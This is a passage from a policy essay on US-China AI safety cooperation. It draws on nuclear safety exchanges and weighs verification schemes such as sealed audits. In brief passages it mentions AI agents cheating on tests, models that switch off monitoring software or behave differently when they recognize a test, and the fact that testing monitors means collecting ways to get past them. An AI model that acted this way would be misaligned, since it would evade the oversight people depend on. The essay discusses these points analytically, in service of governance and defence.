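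The two countries' bodies are therefore a poor match. The American center tests models, but its international mandate is defensive. CnAISDA exists to talk to foreigners and does no testing itself, so American engineers who wanted to compare results would have to work with its member organizations, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the think tank CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. All three have tested models, although Singer and colleagues say the quality of the work is sometimes unclear.

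In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy, a member of CnAISDA, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organizations that it considers a security risk. Engineers at the center, which is part of the same department, could still discuss published research with the academy, but they might need a license to send it controlled software. Another CnAISDA member, a research center under China's industry ministry, has an arm that provides services to the military industry, which would give an American security officer some grounds to object to it.

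China has also set up a much broader organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and it launched a year later with 29 countries. Li said its purpose was to help countries, especially developing ones, share the benefits of AI, and to coordinate their rules and standards. Mitrany would have preferred something narrower. An organization for AI in general has to deal with trade, development and regulation before it gets to how to test a model. The new organization does give Beijing another place to promote its standards, which may make membership of the Western-led network less attractive.

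### Displaced or preserved

Critics and defenders of the security turn disagree about how it affected safety work. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in detail that talk of an arms race has weakened safety standards. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought society should decide how much risk to accept, and engineers should then measure whether a technology stays within that limit. For nuclear power, he recommended a limit of 100 deaths a year per million people.

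Nobody has set a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organizations have filled the gap with their own looser standards, which they justify by pointing to China and to speculative existential risks. In the process, terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" have lost much of the meaning they had in engineering. This is also an objection to functionalism, because Starr considered letting technical experts decide which risks are acceptable a sign of an autocratic society.

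Khlaaf and Myers West mainly criticize the companies and the AI safety movement, not the renaming of the institutes. If they are right, the trouble started while the institutes still had "safety" in their names, and changing the names back would not help.

Part of their criticism applies to the American center. Its figures of 94% and 8% show that DeepSeek's model is easier to misuse than the American ones, but not whether 8% is acceptable. A mediocre American model can look safe when the standard is a Chinese competitor. But the institutes had no limit on acceptable misuse before 2025 either, so the new mandate can't have loosened one. Their joint test of Anthropic's model in 2024 also compared it with other models, and they declined to say whether it was safe to release.

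MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change to the American institute as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie was writing for an advocacy group that wanted the institute to survive, and so had good reason to praise the decision. But Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had also reported that an early draft of the announcement gave the agency largely the same responsibilities. The institute's director had left in February and the new administration disliked the word "safety", but a national security mission gave officials a reason to keep an organization they might otherwise have closed.

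The center's output since its renaming is rough evidence that the security mandate has not displaced safety work. NIST's news list for the center has 16 items from that period. Five are assessments of Chinese models, and the list omits at least one more, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. Most of the rest is technical work that the old institute could have published, including guidance on the statistics of model testing, a review of how to monitor models after release, and practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The center has also studied how AI agents cheat on tests, a standard topic in safety research.

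The British evidence is stronger. Two months after it was renamed, the AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which has no obvious connection to crime or foreign enemies. It also tests American models in public, and in 2026 it reported that GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested at hacking, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

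The American center has listed no full evaluation of an American model since it was renamed, although its reports on Chinese models use American ones for comparison. The old institute published such evaluations in its first full year. The center may still evaluate American models privately, as it did for OpenAI, but the public now learns much more from it about the flaws of Chinese models than about those of American models, which more Americans use.

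Some work did disappear, including Britain's work on bias, which it dropped openly. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the American institute's outside partners, and had added a request to reduce "ideological bias". People who worry mainly about discrimination by AI systems can fairly say that security displaced the safety work they care about most.

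For accidents, misuse and loss of control, the second reading fits the published work better, particularly in Britain. But there is little public evidence about funding, and Congress gave the American institute only about $10 million in 2024, so there wasn't much to preserve. The center's mandate also covers only unclassified evaluations, so any classified ones are left to other agencies and the public can't see them.

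The American case only partly supports the barrier argument's premise that security agencies gain authority over AI. Defense and intelligence officials help design the tests, but a civilian agency still runs the center and publishes much of what it learns.

The security mandate has probably helped the center get access to American models. For the Kimi K3 comparison, it tested American models with their safeguards switched off, which outsiders normally can't do. An American company that agrees to this gets a free security check and some goodwill in Washington. Z.ai has much less reason to agree because the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

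## Nuclear safety technology shared with, and withheld from, rivals

Nuclear weapons are a harder test than AI for the argument that securitization blocks technical cooperation. Governments have treated them as decisive for national survival since 1945, their design is secret by law, and the scientists who build them need permission to talk to foreigners. If rivals shared safety work even on these weapons, securitization can't be an absolute barrier.

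### Coded locks

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The soldiers who guard the weapon can't arm it without the code, which commanders keep elsewhere and send only with an order to fire. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses. American engineers developed these locks around 1960, when the United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, and President Kennedy ordered them for those weapons in June 1962.

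PALs protect against theft and disobedience. They don't stop a leader from ordering an attack, and they do little about accidents. Engineers deal with accidents in other ways, such as one-point safety, which means a weapon will produce no significant nuclear yield if its conventional explosive goes off at any single point.

Locks that prevented unauthorized launches of Soviet weapons made Americans safer without making the weapons more powerful. Without them, a mutinous officer could have destroyed an American city against Moscow's wishes, and American leaders would have had minutes to decide whether they were under general attack. The locks might still have helped the Soviet military a little, because a government that trusts its locks can spread its weapons more widely and keep more of them ready to fire.

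In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks at an arms control conference in Michigan. The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to hear about them and build its own. McNaughton explained what the locks were for and roughly how they worked, but did not share circuit designs. The Soviet Union later installed locks on its weapons, though it is unclear how much the American disclosure contributed. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the episode as a precedent for AI, since the United States may again want to make its competitors safer for its own sake.

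China asked the United States for help with permissive action links (PALs) in 1982 and was refused, according to Hecker (2026) in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. The request was made to Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, when he visited China's test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts also let him walk through the tunnels and take rock samples home. Agnew passed the request on to Washington, where Energy Department officials said that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very shortsighted.

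The legal argument was weak. The treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, and it counts China as a nuclear-weapon state because China tested a bomb before 1967. American secrecy law would have been a better reason to refuse. The idea of a coded lock had been public for twenty years, so the Chinese presumably wanted engineering help, which could have revealed how American warheads work. By 1994 Los Alamos suspected that China had got help with PALs from Russia instead.

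### Ideas and detailed help

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding tried to explain this uneven record by comparing American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including attempts that failed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, identifies the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides as two factors in Ding's explanation.

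A government can share a simple safety idea in a speech, and a rival's engineers can work out the rest without either side showing the other a weapon. More complex safety technology requires the two sides to work together. An engineer who fits a lock to a warhead must know the warhead's wiring to make sure that a thief can't bypass the lock and that it opens when a genuine order arrives. A foreign adviser would learn some of the host's secrets, and might reveal some of their own country's in explaining what works. Governments accept that risk only if they trust each other.

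The PAL cases fit this account better than the view that states share safety technology with friends and withhold it from enemies. The United States volunteered the idea of PALs to the Soviet Union, its main enemy, in 1962. Twenty years later it refused to give detailed help to China, which was then aligned with it against Moscow.

The Russian case fits too, but it has other explanations. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American weapons scientists worked closely with their Russian counterparts to secure nuclear material. They had some trust to build on, because American and Soviet teams had measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988. But Russia was also in economic and political turmoil, which made the danger of theft urgent. And it had much less to learn than China, since the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests, compared with 45 or 46 for China. A realist would also have predicted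 more help for Russia than for China.

Trust is hard to measure separately from the cooperation it is supposed to explain. It also matters whose trust is considered, since scientists can trust each other when their governments don't.

### How the laboratory exchange began

American and Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting each other for years before their governments set up a formal program. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University with close ties to China's weapons program, was responsible for much of this contact. In 1988 he brought five Chinese weapons scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, known as the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. In 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites. The Chinese knew that only two of them were full-fledged weapons scientists; the other three were connected with American intelligence.

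Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, wanted to build on these visits. Los Alamos had concluded that China relied on careful handling to keep its warheads safe and apparently had not designed them for one-point safety. Hecker also worried about how well China guarded its nuclear material. Before a visit in 1994, Yang advised him to come either as a scientist and deal with the weapons laboratory, or as an official and deal with the military, with "no mixing." This advice resembled Mitrany's distinction between technical and political cooperation.

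In July 1994 the State Department asked the Energy Department to set up scientific contacts with China in support of American arms control policy (Prindle 1998, *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*). Prindle managed the China programs at Sandia, which took part along with Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body, also took part.

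After visiting the Chinese academy that October, Hecker recommended starting with basic science, defense conversion, protection of nuclear material and weapons safety. The State Department limited the program to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material. This excluded warhead safety, in which the Chinese had shown particular interest. Officials were worried about Chinese espionage and about China's links to weapons programs in Pakistan and North Korea.

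They had some reason for caution. During the week that Hecker's group spent at the academy, the academy's scientists tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur without telling their guests. Hecker learned much later that the test had helped China develop more advanced warheads.

Officials from six American agencies oversaw the exchange. They approved every topic, and the embassy in Beijing approved every activity, according to *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). Only two people at each American laboratory worked on the program, and each country paid its own way. Hecker found the bureaucracy "stifling" and writes that it led Los Alamos to lose its close ties with Chinese weapons scientists. The scientists trusted each other enough to go further, but they could work only on the topics officials had approved.

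### What the laboratories did

The largest project was a mid-1998 demonstration near Beijing of how to guard and track nuclear material. The Chinese supplied a vault-like room, real nuclear material and instruments to measure it without opening the containers. The Americans supplied security sensors, a display that controlled entry and alarms, and accounting software. Together, these could show who had entered the room and whether any material was missing. A country without this information may not notice a theft until someone tries to sell the plutonium.

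Livermore and Los Alamos also worked with a Chinese institute on atmospheric modeling to help verify a ban on nuclear tests. The models work backward from material detected in the air to estimate where it came from and how much escaped.

At a workshop in Beijing in August 1997, Americans explained how their weapons scientists help decide which goods need export controls. Eighteen Chinese scientists traveled 28 hours to attend. China issued new rules on nuclear exports that same week, and a representative of the Chinese academy said the government would have to listen to its experts.

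The Chinese side had its own secrets to protect. In 1996 the Americans proposed recording mine explosions in both countries, so that monitors could learn to tell them from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests declined because the data might reveal how powerful those tests had been. Its concern was technically sound. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield Y from its seismic magnitude m with a formula of the form

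m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where b is typically about 0.75 and a depends on the local geology. An error of 0.3 in a changes the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. Better data on how seismic waves travel through China could have reduced that error for every Chinese test that foreign stations had already recorded. The same measurements would have served both arms control and American intelligence.

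### The Cox Committee and the end of the exchange

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under the Republican Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee extended its investigation to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 an informant had given the CIA a classified Chinese document with information about the W-88, a compact warhead for submarine missiles, and investigators suspected that the information had come from an American laboratory.

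The committee finished its classified report in January 1999, and the White House released some of the conclusions that month. In February the Chinese told their American partners that work on verifying the test ban would have to wait. They postponed visits, withdrew from a meeting at an American laboratory, and later canceled other activities. On March 6 The New York Times reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced the firing of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him for the government's treatment.

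So China was the side that broke off contact, although American agencies and members of Congress also strongly discouraged such contact. The Chinese began to withdraw three months before NATO bombed their embassy in Belgrade in May, and they later named the Cox report as the obstacle. The bombing would have made any quick return difficult.

### Competing judgments of the report

The public version, released in May 1999, alleged that China had stolen design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles, and said that security at the laboratories did not meet even minimal standards. The committee's Republicans and Democrats unanimously endorsed the conclusions, which the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee called a "wake-up call" in *Preventing Nuclear Espionage* (1999). A separate review under former senator Warren Rudman also found that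 the Energy Department had a dismal record on security.

Critics thought the report claimed far more than its evidence supported. Johnston and colleagues, a group organized at Stanford University, found factual errors, misquoted sources and little evidence for the broadest allegations of theft. One of them, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, also objected in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the report counted the alleged losses from scientific contact without weighing them against the benefits. Some of these critics had an interest in the outcome. The physicist who defended the exchange for the Stanford group worked at Livermore, and the group's editor had once directed the laboratory. The critics also acknowledged that the classified version might contain evidence they had not seen.

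In April 1999, a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reached the more balanced conclusion that China had obtained classified American weapons information through espionage, including at least basic design information on the W-88, and that this had probably sped up its program. But the panel thought China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. It could not determine how much China had learned from spying and how much from scientific contacts, publications or its own research. It recommended a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, which it noted could be valuable for safety.

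The Jeremiah panel's view is the most convincing. On that view, the Cox Committee was right to criticize the laboratories' security but had little basis for blaming the exchange. The exchange's workshops began in 1996, a year after the informant handed over the W-88 document, so they can't have been the source of its information. The looser visits of the 1980s and early 1990s are harder to rule out, though nobody has shown that they were the source.

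Hecker's account contains a better argument for caution than the Cox report's allegations of theft. Hecker believes that the Chinese were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked their computer codes. China then rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines. Hecker means this as a rebuttal to the charge that China succeeded simply by stealing. But it also suggests that legal, unclassified contact can strengthen a rival in ways that classification rules do nothing to prevent.

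### What survived

In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation. The Chinese general in charge would agree only if the Americans stated in writing that the earlier exchange had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial," because officials still believed what the Cox report had implied.

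The general had personal reasons to insist. Many Chinese people had also believed the report and concluded that their celebrated weapons scientists had copied from the Americans. Some of the scientists felt that even their family and friends doubted them. The accusation was meant for an American audience, but it humiliated the Chinese specialists whose support the exchange needed.

Cooperation with civilian institutes recovered. American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and a jointly planned nuclear security training center opened near Beijing in 2016. Hecker believes that Chinese civilian experts passed some of these improvements on to the country's weapons sites, but he can't say how many because the Americans had lost direct contact. By 2026 official work on nuclear security had stopped as well. NTI (2026),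 an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, blames strategic competition. It still holds unofficial meetings of experts from both countries, including one at the training center that July.

Treating nuclear weapons as a matter of survival kept safety cooperation between rivals shallow but did not rule it out. The United States gave the Soviet Union the idea of a lock for nuclear weapons and helped China guard its nuclear material, but it wouldn't help China make its warheads safer. Treating the weapons this way also left the exchange with China exposed to scandal. Strict controls protected American secrets, but they couldn't protect the program from an accusation about a leak that predated its first workshop. A joint AI safety project could end the same way if someone stole a model from an unrelated company.

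### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They often point out that AI is software, that it develops much faster than nuclear technology did, that private companies lead the field, and that compliance is hard to verify. There has also been no event like the bombing of Hiroshima to make governments agree on the danger. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because we can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

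The American government owned every American PAL and could decide whom to tell about it. AI companies own many of the best AI safety methods and can usually publish them without government permission, which makes an official policy of withholding them harder to enforce. But the government can't promise a rival detailed help from engineers it doesn't employ, and a company may refuse to help a Chinese competitor for purely commercial reasons.

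AI models are also easy to copy. A PAL sits inside a weapon in a guarded bunker, but a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Hatz notes that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Anyone who downloads them can make more copies and train the safeguards away. Even if Beijing required every Chinese company to put a lock on its models, the copies already in circulation would stay unlocked. Theft is also more serious, because a stolen model works as soon as the thief has enough computing power, while a country that steals a warhead design still needs plutonium, factories and probably tests.

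Some AI safety methods also make a model better, whereas a PAL doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, began partly as safety research and helped turn them into popular products. Officials who already care a lot about a rival's gains therefore have a reason to refuse to share AI safety methods that they didn't have with PALs. RAND warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer could also advance its capabilities, and suggests that the United States may do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting than technical matters.

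That advice would have ruled out McNaughton's speech, which covered a technical matter and gave away very little. But Ding's distinction between sharing an idea and giving detailed help is less reliable for AI. The Soviet Union needed years of engineering to build a working coded lock from the idea, but a capable AI laboratory can sometimes use an idea within days of reading about it. Even a general description may therefore give a rival most of what it needs.

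## Which AI safety research rivals could share

Taking AI safety research out of the security domain only makes sense if researchers can separate it from work that makes AI more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues tried systematically to find out where this is possible. They asked what could go wrong if rivals cooperated on each of four areas of research, counting both joint projects and parallel work toward an agreed goal as cooperation. They left the benefits for others to study.

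American and Chinese researchers were already working together on AI safety. From 2017 until at least 2022, Americans who wrote papers on the subject had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, though most of their papers had no foreign author.

### The tests

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities for harm. On capabilities, they distinguish between a joint project that improves the best AI in the world, which would be a problem for a government that wants to be the only one to have it, and one that only helps a rival catch up, which would be a problem for whoever is ahead.

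Most of the sensitive information at issue is about things other than AI. For example, researchers need to know the weak points of a country's power grid to estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to it. Opportunities for harm include sabotage, such as hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will use.

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) distinguishes spreading knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems from accidentally revealing what one's own systems can do. For example, an engineer who asks a foreign colleague how to stop a model from switching off its monitoring software hints that a model back home does this, even without sharing a method.

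### The four areas

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

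Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation. Their ratings are their own judgments, and they give reasons for them but no scoring method.

Verification research develops ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. It includes audits whose results outsiders can confirm, tamper-resistant ways to track the use of AI chips, watermarks that identify AI-generated media, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. This research poses little capabilities risk because the parties can agree in advance what to check, as members of the Open Skies Treaty did when they allowed foreign observation flights only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Formal verification poses the most capabilities risk because it can uncover properties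 that the developers didn't know about, but it is far from working on language models. The main dangers of verification research overall are that engineers reveal how their hardware works, or that one side plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and best practices. They get the lowest rating on every test because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Rivals could agree on how developers should identify risks and what level of risk is unacceptable, or on what counts as an AI incident and who must report it. They could also review the scientific evidence together, as 30 countries including the United States and China did for an interim report in May 2024. Discussing standards for protecting model weights in detail is riskier, since it could reveal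 weaknesses in existing defenses. Governments also use standards to favor their own companies, although Bucknall and colleagues consider Chinese abuse of the process the exception rather than the rule.

The assumption of shared knowledge doesn't always hold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted it systematically, so a detailed protocol for such tests would have taught them something. That is a good reason to write one if the aim is to prevent accidents, but it also means the "minimal" rating is too generous.

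The risks of sharing infrastructure, meaning tools and equipment, vary a lot. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes Inspect, its software for running tests, so sharing it with rivals would reveal little. A shared computing cluster is riskier because researchers could use it to build a dangerous model as well as to study one, though each partner could watch what the other was doing. The third proposal is to work together on testing the systems that monitor and control AI models. Bucknall and colleagues think this avoids the risks of testing the models themselves. That seems optimistic, since testing a monitor well involves collecting ways to get past it.

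Evaluations measure what models can do and how they behave. Rivals could safely work together on making the results more reliable, for example by detecting when test questions have leaked into a model's training data. They could also study the theory of measurement or test for false and biased content. Collaborating on tests of weapons-related skills is riskier because these tests draw on secret expertise and elicitation methods, as in the biological weapons example.

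So the risk depends more on the project than on the area. A government that approved research by area would allow some risky verification work and reject harmless work on evaluations. The paper also leaves out most research on making models behave well, including alignment and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Some of the best examples of safety research that also improves capabilities come from these fields.

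### A favorable example: a sealed audit

Suppose a Chinese company says its new model refuses at least 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks. American officials want to check, but the company won't hand over the model. The Americans won't hand over their test questions either, because the company could then train the model to pass.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes an existing proposal for this problem, called attestable audits. The test runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that hardware seals off so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter what happens there. An audit between rivals could work like this:

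1. The company runs the model file through a public formula that produces a short string of characters. The string doesn't reveal the model, but any change to the file would produce a different string. The Americans do the same with their questions. Cryptographers call these strings commitments.
2. Both sides read the grading program and approve it.
3. Each side loads its encrypted file into the sealed hardware, which checks the files against the strings.
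4. The hardware runs the test and releases the score, with a signed statement of which program, model and questions produced it.

The two sides exchange a grading program and a score. A score out of 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, so it reveals at most log₂ 1,001, or about 10, bits of information. A list of which questions the model refused could reveal 1,000 bits, so the parties should release only the score.

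The Americans could still cheat by filling the test with questions about something else, such as the model's military knowledge, so the company would need evidence that the secret questions match their declared subject. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls for research on this kind of evidence but accepts that it may never be perfect.

Developing the audit together takes even less sharing than using it. The engineers can build it around a model that anyone can download and public questions, so neither country's secret models or tests are involved. They can then try to cheat, for instance by swapping the model after step 1, and tell each other what worked. The main remaining risk is that one side finds a flaw and keeps it to itself.

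### An unfavorable example: a joint hacking test

Now suppose the two governments want to build a test of whether a model can shut down part of a power grid. Their engineers would copy a control network, plant realistic flaws in it and write a program that detects a successful attack. They would also give the model the tools and prompts that make it most effective.

Each side would have to reveal something about its own grid to decide which flaws are realistic. Either country could use the tools and prompts directly in its hacking operations. Joint tests of unreleased models would also give each side a chance to tamper with the other's models.

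The grading program causes a less obvious problem because, as RAND points out, a test of hacking ability could also help train that ability. A developer can let a model attack the network 10,000 times. If 1% of the attempts succeed, the program picks out those 100, and the developer trains the model to repeat what worked. The success rate rises, and the developer repeats the process. Without the program, experts would have to check all 10,000 attempts. The partners therefore can't share the software for measuring the danger without also sharing a tool that helps create it.

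A sealed audit would let the Americans test a Chinese model without either side handing over the network or the grading program. This could make some evaluations less risky to share, which is a good reason to work on verification first. But both sides would still learn how well the model hacks, and a security agency would regard that as intelligence.

### Seatbelts and brakes

RAND objects that, even if no secrets leak, sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organizations "drive faster and more dangerously". Owners will use a more reliable model in more places, including the armed forces. The United States might then face a stronger competitor, a crisis caused by a military system that is safer than before but still unreliable, or an accident that spreads beyond China. American officials had similar worries about giving Pakistan coded locks for its nuclear weapons.

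If all accidents are equally bad, sharing a safety method increases total harm when it causes use to grow by a larger factor than the accident rate falls. Suppose China uses an AI system at 100 sites, and 2% of them have a serious accident each year, which makes two accidents. A safety method that halves the rate reduces this to one. But if the improvement persuades China to use the system at 300 sites, there will be three. Nobody has measured either factor for AI.

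RAND also gives examples of safety research that directly improves capabilities. Training a model on people's ratings can teach it Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. In a few cases, interpretability research has inspired more efficient model designs, which are no safer but help developers who are short of chips, as many in China are.

The reply is that a rival's unsafe AI also harms you. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that engagement can reduce the risk of catastrophes that cross borders. If a technique makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. In the decision rule used earlier, that gives 25 − 2λ, so an official would approve the exchange unless λ, the weight on the rival's gains, were at least 12.5. (This treats a percentage point of safety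 as equal to a percentage point of capability.)

Which argument is stronger depends on what the rival would do without help, and RAND's is much stronger for autonomous weapons than for chatbots. Chinese companies release chatbots whether or not Americans share safety methods, so withholding a safeguard against biological misuse mostly makes those chatbots more dangerous. But an army might hold back an autonomous weapon it doesn't trust, so sharing a method that makes the weapon more reliable could lead the army to use it.

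RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but says that even a few months' lead could matter. That is true of capabilities, but withholding a safety method leaves Chinese models without that safeguard for a few more months.

RAND therefore prefers nontechnical subjects, which also include thresholds for dangerous behavior and how to run a safety institute. Americans could learn from such talks too, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. RAND concedes that some of these talks could also encourage faster deployment.

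RAND's list is close to what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols, so they agree on the safest place to start. They also agree that a rival can learn how to build dangerous capabilities from the tests for them. They seem to differ on verification, because it is technical research and RAND would rather avoid technical cooperation. But RAND doesn't discuss verification, and its reasons for caution mostly don't apply there, since a tool that proves which model was tested, for example, doesn't make the model better at hacking.

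### Judgments from 2026

Several writers have since argued for more technical exchange than RAND wanted. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that government experts share testing protocols and ways to keep models under control. They don't discuss how this might help the other side build more capable models. Sheehan also wants the two countries to share approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities, but he acknowledges that testing for a capability can come close to building it. If technical talks prove too risky, he would shift them to broader approaches to testing.

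*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a conference in May. Its more than 100 contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. According to the paper, research on managing AI's risks is often an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Its first example is thresholds for unacceptable risk, a choice both 2025 analyses would support. It also lists risk evaluations and cites Bucknall and colleagues in support, although they rated evaluations as a harder area for cooperation.

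Rivals have some reason to be bolder about sharing safety research than in 2025. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, several developers can no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help someone make biological weapons. Models that anyone can download are only 3 to 12 months behind the best. Good safety tests are therefore more useful now, even if sharing them is as risky as before. However, people who attend a conference on cooperation are likely to favor it, so their agreement is weak evidence of what security officials would accept.

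### Whether verification can protect secrets yet

Much of the technology for a sealed audit exists, but not in a form that rivals could rely on. Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious work could make it possible to verify rules on AI in data centers. Part of their plan is a neutral data center that both sides build and guard, where tests run on secret data that neither side can see. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. They warn that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them.

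The biggest problem for rivals is trusting the chip. Chinese engineers have to worry that an American-designed chip contains a backdoor, and Americans would have the same worry about a Chinese one. Harack and colleagues say nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Separate devices on the network could use older, simpler chips that both sides make or inspect together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI computers, but so far it is only a schematic design.

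Scale is another problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that the sealed mode on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread across several chips, and the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. Testing a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so audits should become practical sooner. But *Beyond Training* found in September 2026 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documented running its models in sealed mode. It estimated that companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it.

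A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation ran correctly without revealing the data, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that such proofs require a lot of computation for AI, while methods that require less, such as comparing fingerprints of a model's internal activity, give only statistical assurance.

Pilot projects have begun. Amodo, an engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a system on a rack of Nvidia chips that checks a declared computation by repeating it. Because Amodo develops this technology, it has an interest in sounding optimistic. A project it describes at another company, Lucid Computing, may be more informative, because a government-funded team there tries to defeat the verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including the failures. *Mechanisms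 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that countries will depend on low-tech methods if they need verification before such work is finished. It recommends building AI data centers away from military sites, so that close monitoring exposes fewer secrets.

In November 2026, Western and Chinese researchers published a joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that some mechanisms are more mature than others. Their paper shows that researchers from both sides can study verification together, though building hardware that both governments trust is much harder.

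Even perfect verification couldn't show whether a test was good, only whether it was run honestly. Some models, for example, now behave differently when they recognize a test. Verification also couldn't show what a rival does with a shared idea. Harack and colleagues expect the risk of misuse to remain the main limit on agreements to share knowledge.

### What leaks and who decides

Harack and colleagues consider it feasible today for states to share knowledge of AI risks, provided the sending state finds the risk of misuse tolerable. Engineers can estimate what an exchange would reveal, but deciding how much is acceptable is a political judgment they have no authority to make.

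Such judgments can change quickly, as they did with Anthropic's models. On June 9, 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked sensitive questions about biology and hacking. Three days later, the American government issued an export control order that restricted foreign access, and Anthropic withdrew the model. MacCarthy and Schonander report that by mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Companies make such decisions too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to an earlier version of Mythos. These decisions were about products, but joint research that tested an American model would need approval from the same officials and executives.

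The sealed audit also requires political decisions about where to keep the hardware, who guards it and who writes the questions. Engineers can limit the leaked information to about 10 bits, but they can't decide what happens if the company promised 95% and the model scores 94%.

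## AI as a threat to humanity or to both rivals at once

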